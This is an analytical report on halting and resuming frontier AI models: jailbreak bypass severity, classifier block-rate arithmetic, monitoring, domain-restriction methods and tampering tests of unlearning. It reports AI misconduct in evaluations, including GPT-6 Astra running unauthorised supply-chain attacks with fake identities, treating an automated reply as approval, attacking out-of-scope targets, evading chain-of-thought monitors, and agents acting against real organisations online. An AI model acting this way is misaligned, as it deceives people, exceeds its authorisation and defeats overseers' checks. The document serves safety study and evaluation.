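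It is also unclear what Anthropic had to show to get its models back. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments and "significant progress" after weeks of negotiation. The article argues that companies need to know in advance what standards they must meet. The negotiation succeeded, but it didn't establish a condition for resumption that another developer could follow.

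### Whether the bypass exposed anything new

Anthropic disputes that the bypass was dangerous. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concludes that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

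The government's position is harder to assess. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said when the directive arrived that it had not received detailed written support for that position.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. If Haiku 4.5 could exploit the flaws, testing on them couldn't show whether the technique also works on harder problems. A better test would apply the technique to tasks that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability that weaker models lack, but its announcement describes only the comparison with other models.

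The dispute was difficult to settle partly because nobody had agreed on how to measure the severity of a bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale. It proposes four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do as much | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts |
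| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It requires specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic is right, and probably low on breadth. The criteria at least separate questions that were conflated in the dispute.

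The four scores have some awkward features, though. Capability gain is a form of marginal risk, so a bypass is rated less severe as rival models improve, even if it gives an attacker the same help as before. Discoverability can go from low to high overnight if someone posts the technique online. The draft doesn't yet explain how to combine the scores. Its example of the most severe class is a bypass that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and a regulator would want to act well before that. The scale is also meant mainly to guide how quickly developers respond. Anthropic itself points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to step in.

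The bypasses that worry Anthropic most are *universal jailbreaks*, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour rather than just one task. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5, but that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

Government testing supports both parts of that statement. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, summarised two years of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) work to December 2025. AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about fortyfold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks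 against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, the time experts need to find them becomes a less reliable measure of protection.

### What a 99% block rate means over many attempts

Suppose a classifier blocks each attempt with a probability of 0.99, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

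An attacker who fails 99 times in 100 is therefore more likely than not to succeed within 100 tries, and has a 95% chance of succeeding within 300.

Real attempts are not independent. If an attacker sends the same text twice, the classifier will probably classify it the same way both times. In the extreme case, 1% of wordings always work and the rest never do, so someone with only one wording has a 1% chance of success however many times they send it. But an attacker who learns something from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt could do better than 63%.

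Monitoring also changes the calculation, because a blocked attempt can draw attention to the account. Suppose there is a 5% chance after each blocked attempt that the developer closes the account. The attacker's chance of getting through before that happens is

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

This holds even if he is willing to try forever. But with four accounts the chance rises to about 52%, if the developer doesn't link them to each other. Checking who opens an account may therefore help as much as a better classifier.

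Anthropic's figure of over 99% can't simply go into these formulas, because it applies to one technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to catch. The classifier might block a different technique far less often. An overall rate would depend on the mix of techniques that attackers try, and attackers give up the ones that fail. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Anthropic says the few attempts that get through yield nothing detailed enough to use, while a serious attack might need useful answers to a long series of requests.

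OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that is closer to the real problem. Automated attackers converse with the model and adapt their approach to its answers. They get $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This measures the effect of repeated attempts directly, without assuming that the attempts are independent. OpenAI reports that Astra does better than its earlier models, even though these attackers differ considerably from those used in training.

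### GPT-6 Astra's pause and release

The halt at OpenAI began inside the company, before the model's release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
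- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. Earlier, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

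OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI distrusted the result because the model may have learned about the flaws in the benchmark during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two unreported flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% on Irregular's long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol.

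OpenAI began releasing this model on 3 September but kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI declined to name the companies. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

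For everyone else, the first safeguard is refusal. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra's failure rate was about four-fifths lower (8.5% versus 41%).

According to the system card, OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers, and takes the prompts in its fixed test sets from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so neither number is a rate for ordinary use. These prompts put Sol at a disadvantage. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of them from an attacker it had not used for training.

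The classifiers should stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. If they caught 90% of those requests, only 0.85% of these hostile prompts would succeed. This again assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the model may get past the classifiers for the same reason.

The two halts also differed in who made the decisions. A government stopped Fable 5 and later let it return. OpenAI itself wrote Astra's threshold, tested the model, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves and need real oversight. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing a result that delayed its own product, but it could have set a lower bar for resuming, and outsiders would have had few ways to object.

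### A model that acts without a malicious user

Limits on users do little if the model starts an attack that nobody requested. AISI tested for this before Astra's release, in a simulation with the cyber classifiers switched off. It was looking for unauthorised *supply-chain attacks*, which plant harmful code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results:

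| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before an attack. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on other targets.

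The model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such behaviour, so the 29.2% indicates what the model may do when those safeguards are absent or fail.

The two newer models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI set up tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. OpenAI had designed this test in response to the Hugging Face incident, and perhaps its training improved Astra's behaviour in similar situations more than in others. The company later added a note to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

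OpenAI's second line of defence is monitoring, using an internal system it described in August. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators that use more computing. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. A response within an hour would be soon enough to interrupt an attack lasting most of a day, but a model can publish a malicious package in minutes.

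For the public release, OpenAI added a similar system that can automatically stop unauthorised actions when Astra uses tools. It partly depends on reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this has become less dependable, because Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found this mostly in tests that pushed the model to hide, so it isn't evidence that Astra hides things in normal use.

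Testing creates another risk because evaluators need versions with the safeguards off to measure what a model can do. AISI had its own incident when it ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. A restriction therefore has to cover every laboratory that holds an unrestricted version, as well as the public service.

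### Who gets the fuller version

Trusted-access programmes are meant to return the capability to people with a good use for it. Like Fable 5, its successor was issued in a general version (Fable 5.1) and a less restricted one (Mythos 5.1), and Anthropic has two trusted-access programmes for it. The Cyber Verification Program, for defenders, began with less powerful models, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, for professional researchers, relaxes the biology safeguards but leaves the others on, including those for cyber.

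According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. Researchers in other countries had to wait while Anthropic discussed wider access with the US government.

Being left out can have serious consequences. Forlini reports that Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model during the attack by OpenAI's agents only because Anthropic's models had refused to help. Hugging Face's need was urgent and legitimate, but its requests apparently looked too much like an attacker's to pass a classifier. An approval scheme helps in such an emergency only if the organisation joined beforehand.

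Nick Mo, the head of another security company, argues that limits on legitimate customers only make matters worse, because criminals already use open models with the safeguards removed. His argument is somewhat convincing for ordinary attacks, but less so for the skills at which the restricted models are well ahead of the open ones, which are the skills these programmes are supposed to reserve.

Vetting establishes who someone is and where they work, but an approved user may still have bad intentions, or a criminal may take over the account. So the developer still has to monitor approved users, perhaps more closely than others, because they have access to more hazardous capabilities.

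Capable general models may also weaken access controls on other tools. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools offer them only to approved users. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited published information, and what this means for managed access. OpenAI's system card includes a related result from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which a version of Astra without refusal training tried to reproduce six biological models from their published papers. It reached 83% of the original performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same tasks. Restricting access to a specialised tool may not help much if users can get a general model to build a substitute, so developers who do this would also have to consider what general models can build.

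### Changes after a model returns

A developer can change a restriction after a model returns without changing the model's weights. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and in its tests the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, Claude Opus 5. People could then ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

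Anthropic acknowledges that the remaining line is hard to draw. Its example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with that research could easily resemble a request for help with a poison.

The announcement gives a figure for the harmless requests that the new classifier lets through, but none for the hazardous ones. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Readers need both figures to tell whether the classifier has become more accurate or just more permissive.

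Anthropic changed the cyber safeguards in September with Fable 5.1. Claude Code, its programming tool, now interrupts users about 60% less often for cybersecurity reasons, partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits, simulate break-ins or scan finished programs without their source code still go to a weaker model.

In June, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 mostly to find vulnerabilities. Less than three months after the government halted the model over the bypass, much of the same behaviour was openly available in a more capable successor. This fits Anthropic's claim that the behaviour was never very dangerous. It also means that a resumed model's restrictions can change within a few months of the government examining them, unless the terms of its return cover later updates.

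OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general release in November. About two weeks later, AISI reported that the model had taken over its hardened network in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version without the public safeguards. It said that the released model has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests and that wider access requires additional security checks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

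AISI lists safeguards and monitoring among the barriers a real attacker would still face. It didn't try to get past them in this test, so its results can't show how often the public version would have refused. They show what a member of the public might get through a successful universal jailbreak, or what an approved user might get through an ordinary request.

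## Limiting a general model to approved domains

The classifiers around Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra use a *block-list*, which specifies dangerous requests to refuse and allows everything else. A developer could instead use an *allow-list*, which specifies the approved uses and refuses everything else. Suppose a developer resumes a halted model only for tax advice, and someone asks it how to grow a virus. A block-list stops the request only if its authors thought to include virology and the classifier recognises the question. With an allow-list, the software only has to detect that the question isn't about tax.

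An allow-list of approved domains can block dangers that nobody foresaw, which is useful if the tests that led to the halt missed something. But it also blocks harmless uses, such as help with letters, software or medical papers, which were the main argument for partial resumption. The developer could restore some of these uses by adding domains one at a time, perhaps starting with tax and then adding radiology reports.

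PauseAI would exempt narrow systems from its halt, but a general model restricted to tax questions probably wouldn't qualify, since its weights still contain knowledge of virology. How well the restriction works depends on whether the developer puts it in a contract, in the software around the model, or in the model itself.

### Limits in the contract

A contract can forbid customers from using the model for anything but tax. An accountancy firm would probably obey it, but someone planning an attack would ignore it, as they would a licence on open weights.

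The European Union's AI Act gives a provider's statements about use some legal weight. It places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, and usually classifies systems as high-risk based on their *intended purpose*. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), this means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.

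The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this test to general systems. According to the main passage, quoted in Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* warns that a simple exclusion in the terms of service may not be enough. However, European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft's category for systems meant to influence elections leaves out general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against that use.

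The Act is the closest existing rule to a licence by purpose, but it sorts systems into groups with different duties instead of approving a model for one use and forbidding the rest. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and elections but not weapons.

The Act would also be a poor guide to who should be responsible for a halted model. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, explains that whoever decides to put a multi-purpose system to a high-risk use bears the regulatory burden. A regulator that halted a model over its hazardous capabilities would presumably want the developer to stay responsible, whatever its customers had promised.

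### Limits in the software

The cheapest software limit is a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, used system prompts to turn each of a range of models into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt described what the assistant should answer and what it should refuse. The off-topic questions were 3,351 factual questions from MMLU. These are some of the English results:

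| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% |

The best models did well at refusing off-topic questions, but a tax assistant built on Claude 3.5 Haiku would have answered almost anything. When Lei and colleagues disguised the off-topic questions as on-topic ones, most of the open models answered most of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 still refused nearly all of them. In a smaller test of five open models, a model that had answered one disguised question was much more likely to answer others later in the conversation.

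Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder of the system prompt after each question. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 98.4% of the undisguised off-topic questions and still accepted 98.3% of the on-topic ones, but Gemma-3 (27B) refused nearly two-thirds of the on-topic questions. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. The off-topic questions were harmless, so only the system prompt called for refusing them. A request for help with a weapon would also have to get past the model's refusal training.

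A developer can also put a separate gate in front of the model. *SCOPE* (2026) describes one that rejects off-topic requests before the model answers. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a gate that learns only from approved text, so it needs no examples of what the model should refuse. It uses sparse autoencoders to find the ten most active features at each layer and records which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. A request that produces unfamiliar sequences is probably off-topic.

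Shaheen and Mendelson found neighbouring topics much harder to reject than distant ones. On a dataset that divides requests into 150 narrow purposes, the gate's performance with a two-billion-weight model fell sharply. They think the features were too coarse to distinguish different purposes. Such a gate might easily separate tax requests from virology requests, but it would be less reliable at separating one kind of virology request from another.

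### Checking each answer against a small model

These methods have measured error rates but no guarantee, so a new jailbreak may defeat them. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a check that comes with a mathematical bound. For the tax model, it would pair the large general model $L$ with a small *guide* model $G$, trained from scratch on nothing but tax text. It works like this:

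1. The user sends a prompt $x$, and the large model writes an answer $y$.
2. The program calculates how probable that answer was under the large model, given the prompt. It also calculates how probable the same text is under the guide, which never sees the prompt.
3. The program accepts the answer if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le k\,N_y$$

4. If the answer fails, the large model tries again, up to $T$ times in all. If every answer fails, the system declines the request.

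Here $N_y$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $k$ is a threshold the developer chooses. The limit grows with the answer's length because the gap between the two models does too.

Suppose the large model gives each token of its answer a probability of 0.1. If the answer is about tax, the guide might give each token 0.05, so the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1 per token. If the answer is about viruses, the guide might give only 0.01, so the ratio is 10 and the logarithm is about 3.3. With $k = 2$, the program accepts the tax answer and rejects the virus answer.

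Let $M(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the whole system gives the answer $y$. The bound is

$$M(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN_y}\,T\,G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

The program accepts an answer $y$ only if $L(y\mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN_y}G(y)$, so each try produces that answer with at most that probability. Since there are at most $T$ tries, the total probability is at most $T \cdot 2^{kN_y}G(y)$. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so no jailbreak can raise it. For a ten-token answer about viruses, with the numbers above and a single try, the limit is $2^{20} \times 0.01^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$.

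### What the bound leaves open

The bound covers one exact wording at a time, and a harmful answer can have a vast number of wordings. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the limits for all of them. They define a *domain certificate* $\epsilon$, the highest limit for any single off-domain answer, and estimate it from a finite sample of such answers. They suggest that a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from the sample a year would need an $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-9}$.

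This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits each wording of an answer separately. If a harmful answer had a million wordings, each with a limit of $10^{-9}$, their combined limit would be one in a thousand. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so the guarantee would allow up to 315,000 harmful answers a year, though the real number would probably be far lower.

The bound also depends on the quality of the guide. The guide evaluates an answer without its question, so it might accept "Once a year" whether the user asked how often to file a tax return or how often to shower. It is usually too weak to distinguish a correct answer from a similar one with the opposite meaning. Like a classifier, the check protects a model only if its weights stay private.

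Emde and colleagues measured how often the check refuses good answers in medicine, using Llama-3-8B as the large model and a guide with 184 million weights. Their off-domain answers came from a general question-answering dataset with the medical categories removed. When they chose $k$ only to separate medical answers from off-domain ones, the check rejected 99% of the off-domain answers and 1% of the medical ones. The guarantee needs a stricter threshold, and for a certificate of $10^{-5}$ with a single try, the check refused 15% of good answers.

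On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, an answer counts only if it is correct and passes the check. The score fell from 73.4% with no check to 66.7% with a bound of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with a bound of $10^{-10}$. The paper's example uses $10^{-9}$, which is close to the stricter setting, where the system loses about a third of its correct answers. Allowing more tries reduces refusals but loosens the bound in proportion.

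### Training a model to be narrow

Domain certification leaves the hazardous capability in the large model's weights. A model trained to be narrow would lack that capability, so training a narrow model would be a form of removal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such "de-generalised" systems in its research agenda. The guide model is already narrow, but Emde and colleagues found that it performed much worse on its own than the combined system.

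Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied why narrow models are hard to make. They trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. Four easy tasks used four positions each, and a hard task used all sixteen together. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, but none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

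The broadly trained networks probably solved the easy tasks first and then combined the results. Similarly, a model that has read only tax law may never learn enough arithmetic and ordinary English to apply it when giving tax advice. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that developers train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text.

The other approach is to start with a general model and cut it down. *Pruning* deletes the neurons that matter least to the skill the developer wants to keep. In the toy networks, skills often shared neurons. When Michaud and colleagues pruned a network as far as they could without losing one hard task, a little more training often restored part of its ability at another task they had meant to remove. They separated the skills more cleanly by first training the network with a penalty that pushes whole groups of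 weights towards zero unless the wanted task needs them.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model, to specialise it in the programming language Python. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning followed by more training on Python worked better than distillation or training from scratch. However, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. They didn't test what the pruned model could still do outside Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smaller model is safer.

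It is unclear whether a general model's ability is a large collection of specialised skills or comes mostly from a single general method of reasoning. In the first case, a developer should in principle be able to copy out only the skills needed for tax work. In the second, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be very hard to build.

### When the approved domain contains the hazard

Tax and radiology reports are easy cases because neither has much to do with weapons. Vaccine design is harder because vaccine designers need to know how viruses grow, mutate and escape the immune system. An allow-list that includes vaccine design lets through many of the questions that led to the halt.

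Domain certification fails here for the same reason. A hazardous answer about viruses would be fairly ordinary text for a guide trained on vaccine research. If the guide gave each token a probability of 0.05, as the tax guide did for tax, the program would accept the answer. The limit for ten tokens would rise from about $10^{-14}$ to about $10^{-7}$, and the problem would not be detectable from the mathematics.

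Training a narrow model doesn't help either, because a good vaccine model needs that knowledge. The developer could, however, approve tasks instead of whole subjects. A vaccine company might use the model to summarise trial results, prepare documents for regulators and plan refrigerated transport, while designing viral proteins would be blocked or limited to vetted users. That would restore a good deal of useful work. But the software would have to distinguish between closely related tasks, which is what Shaheen and Mendelson's gate did worst.

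Software maintenance has the same problem, since maintainers and attackers both look for flaws. If the list of approved uses lets maintainers search their own programs for flaws, there must also be a way to establish whose program it is.

### Coding agents

Approving a model for coding hardly limits its subject matter. Programs can deal with payroll, laboratory equipment or power stations, and an agent may have to read about these subjects to work on such programs. The agent also changes files, installs software and connects to the internet, so a check on the topic of its answers would miss much of what it does.

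Limits on permissions suit agents better. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested such limits on five families and versions of open models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, using planted instructions meant to lead them into harmful actions. The models chose actions outside their task, but none of the harmful actions went through when the surrounding system granted only the permissions the task required. Two additional security mechanisms made no further difference because there were no harmful actions left to block.

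This is an advantage over instructions alone. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked systems that its instructions had put out of scope. A network that refused those connections would have stopped the attacks whatever the model tried. But the result of zero depends on someone having set the right permissions, a problem *Compromise Is Not Consequence* doesn't claim to solve.

Permissions also can't distinguish good uses of an action from bad ones. An agent that maintains a public software package needs permission to publish new versions, which is the same permission a supply-chain attack uses.

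## Testing whether a capability is gone

One success shows that a model has a capability, but failures can't prove that it lacks one. If a tester asks for a door code and the model doesn't give it, the code may be missing from the weights, or it may still be there but hidden by refusal training or unlearning. The tester may also have asked badly, for example by using the wrong name for the building.

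Wallace and colleagues tested the version of OpenAI's gpt-oss meant for release on written questions about making biological weapons. It scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it beat their rough estimate of an expert's score.

Testers have four main kinds of test, from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What the tester does | What it may mean if the model still fails |
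|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Asks a fixed set of questions | The knowledge is missing, hidden or badly asked for |
| Expert prompting | Rewords requests, gives examples, tries jailbreaks, supplies tools | Nobody found the right prompt |
| Internal activity | Reads or alters the model's activations | The knowledge is stored in a form that the tester's tools don't detect |
| Fine-tuning | Retrains the model and measures how fast the skill returns | The tester used poor data or settings |

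### Benchmark questions

WMDP is weak evidence, even for a benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, where chance is 25%. O'Brien and colleagues tested three language models without showing them the questions, and the models scored 50%, 51% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3, probably hadn't memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended before WMDP came out.

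These shortcuts also distort measurements of how much a safeguard removes. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter had its largest effect on the questions that test knowledge least well. On the 405 questions that all three models got right using shortcuts, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the strongly filtered model 49%, a gap of 24 points. On the remaining 868 questions, the gap was under 9 points.

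A model with no hazardous knowledge could score around 50% by using clues in the options, and so look dangerous. A score close to 25% is also less reassuring than it seems. As with Li and colleagues' unlearned models, the model may be failing to use even those clues, and may still have the knowledge.

### What tampering reveals

Better prompts can reveal some capabilities that a benchmark misses, but nobody can try every prompt. Shankar and colleagues note that most published evaluations of unlearning assume that attackers can only send prompts, which understates the threat to many real systems.

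In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues measured how much such evaluations miss. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, making 65 in total. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the model's activations or weights. The table gives WMDP biology scores (in percent) for the best version from four of the methods. The original model scored 70%.

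| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

In prompting tests, circuit breaking appeared to work almost perfectly, but tampering brought back most of what it had suppressed. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. That is far too little training to teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. TAR resisted tampering best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

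Tests of a model's internal activity can suggest that a capability is gone when it is easy to recover, or that it remains when it has been removed. Li and colleagues' probe could barely read the answers from the activations of a model treated with RMU, but fine-tuning easily undid RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found that altering the activations of their filtered models raised scores on multiple-choice questions, but the same kind of attack failed when the prompt contained no options. They suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions might have wrongly concluded that the filter had failed.

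Fine-tuning tests are also useful for closed models, whose users can't change the weights. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. They then tried a prompt attack that AISI had kept secret from the outside researchers, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60. A score after fine-tuning is therefore a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might recover. It could still be too low, since there were exceptions and all 65 models came from the same fairly small original.

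The result of a fine-tuning test depends on how the tester runs it. The tester has to try several learning rates, as Rosati and colleagues did, and leave some of the facts out of the fine-tuning data, as Deeb and Roger did. The tester also needs a comparison, ideally a similar model never trained on the material, because a figure such as 50 steps is hard to interpret without one.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sets a similar standard. It treats failure at a task as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the task is a prerequisite for that capability and the model "robustly" can't do it. To show that it can't, the tester has to make the kind of effort an attacker with the full weights and code might make, which could include fine-tuning the model on harmful tasks.

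### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a test like this, which it had run on gpt-oss before releasing the weights. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but not build an equivalent from scratch. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and kept the weights of both private. Further training easily brought the refusal rate close to zero without harming the model's general ability.

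They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two models scored about the same on average. The retrained model was generally stronger than the other open models, but usually only slightly. In cybersecurity, the extra training made no clear difference. Every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

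OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what attackers could already do in biology. Testing a retrained version of the model gives much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it shows only that the model was roughly no more dangerous than o3, so the conclusion depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. The comparison with other open models probably exaggerated the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those models in the same way.

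They may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training dataset was small, and they acknowledge that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved the model further. A resumption test for a filtered model would need to include training it on the removed documents, because this directly measures how much protection the filter gives.

The cyber result is also likely to become outdated quickly. Wallace and colleagues blamed most of the failures on general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, rather than a lack of security knowledge. Developers have since greatly reduced those weaknesses, and an attacker can benefit from better tools without changing the model. METR's template requires new tests at least every six months, partly for this reason.

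### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a tester makes $n$ attempts to get hazardous help from a model and all of them fail. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials. Kimi K3 took full control of the target in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 7% on similar tasks.

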